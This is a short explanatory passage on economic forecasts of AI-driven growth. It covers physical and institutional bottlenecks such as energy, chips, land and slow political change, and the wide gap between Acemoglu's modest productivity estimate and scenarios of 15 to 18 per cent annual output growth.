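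Physical limits could also slow AI down, and copying AI can't remove them. Growiec and Prettner list energy, grid quality, cooling and limits on how small chips can be made. They think investment can overcome some of these, and their model assumes that none holds back growth. Jones adds that land and natural resources could become weak links, and Conversable Economist also points to slow organisational and political change. Chip shortages would also affect the software loop, because more AI researchers would have to share computers for their experiments.

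Forecasters weigh these forces very differently. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71 per cent over ten years with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which output grows by up to 18 per cent a year. At the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) get a similarly wide range from one model by varying what AI can do. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and output grows by 15 per cent a year, fast enough to double in five years.
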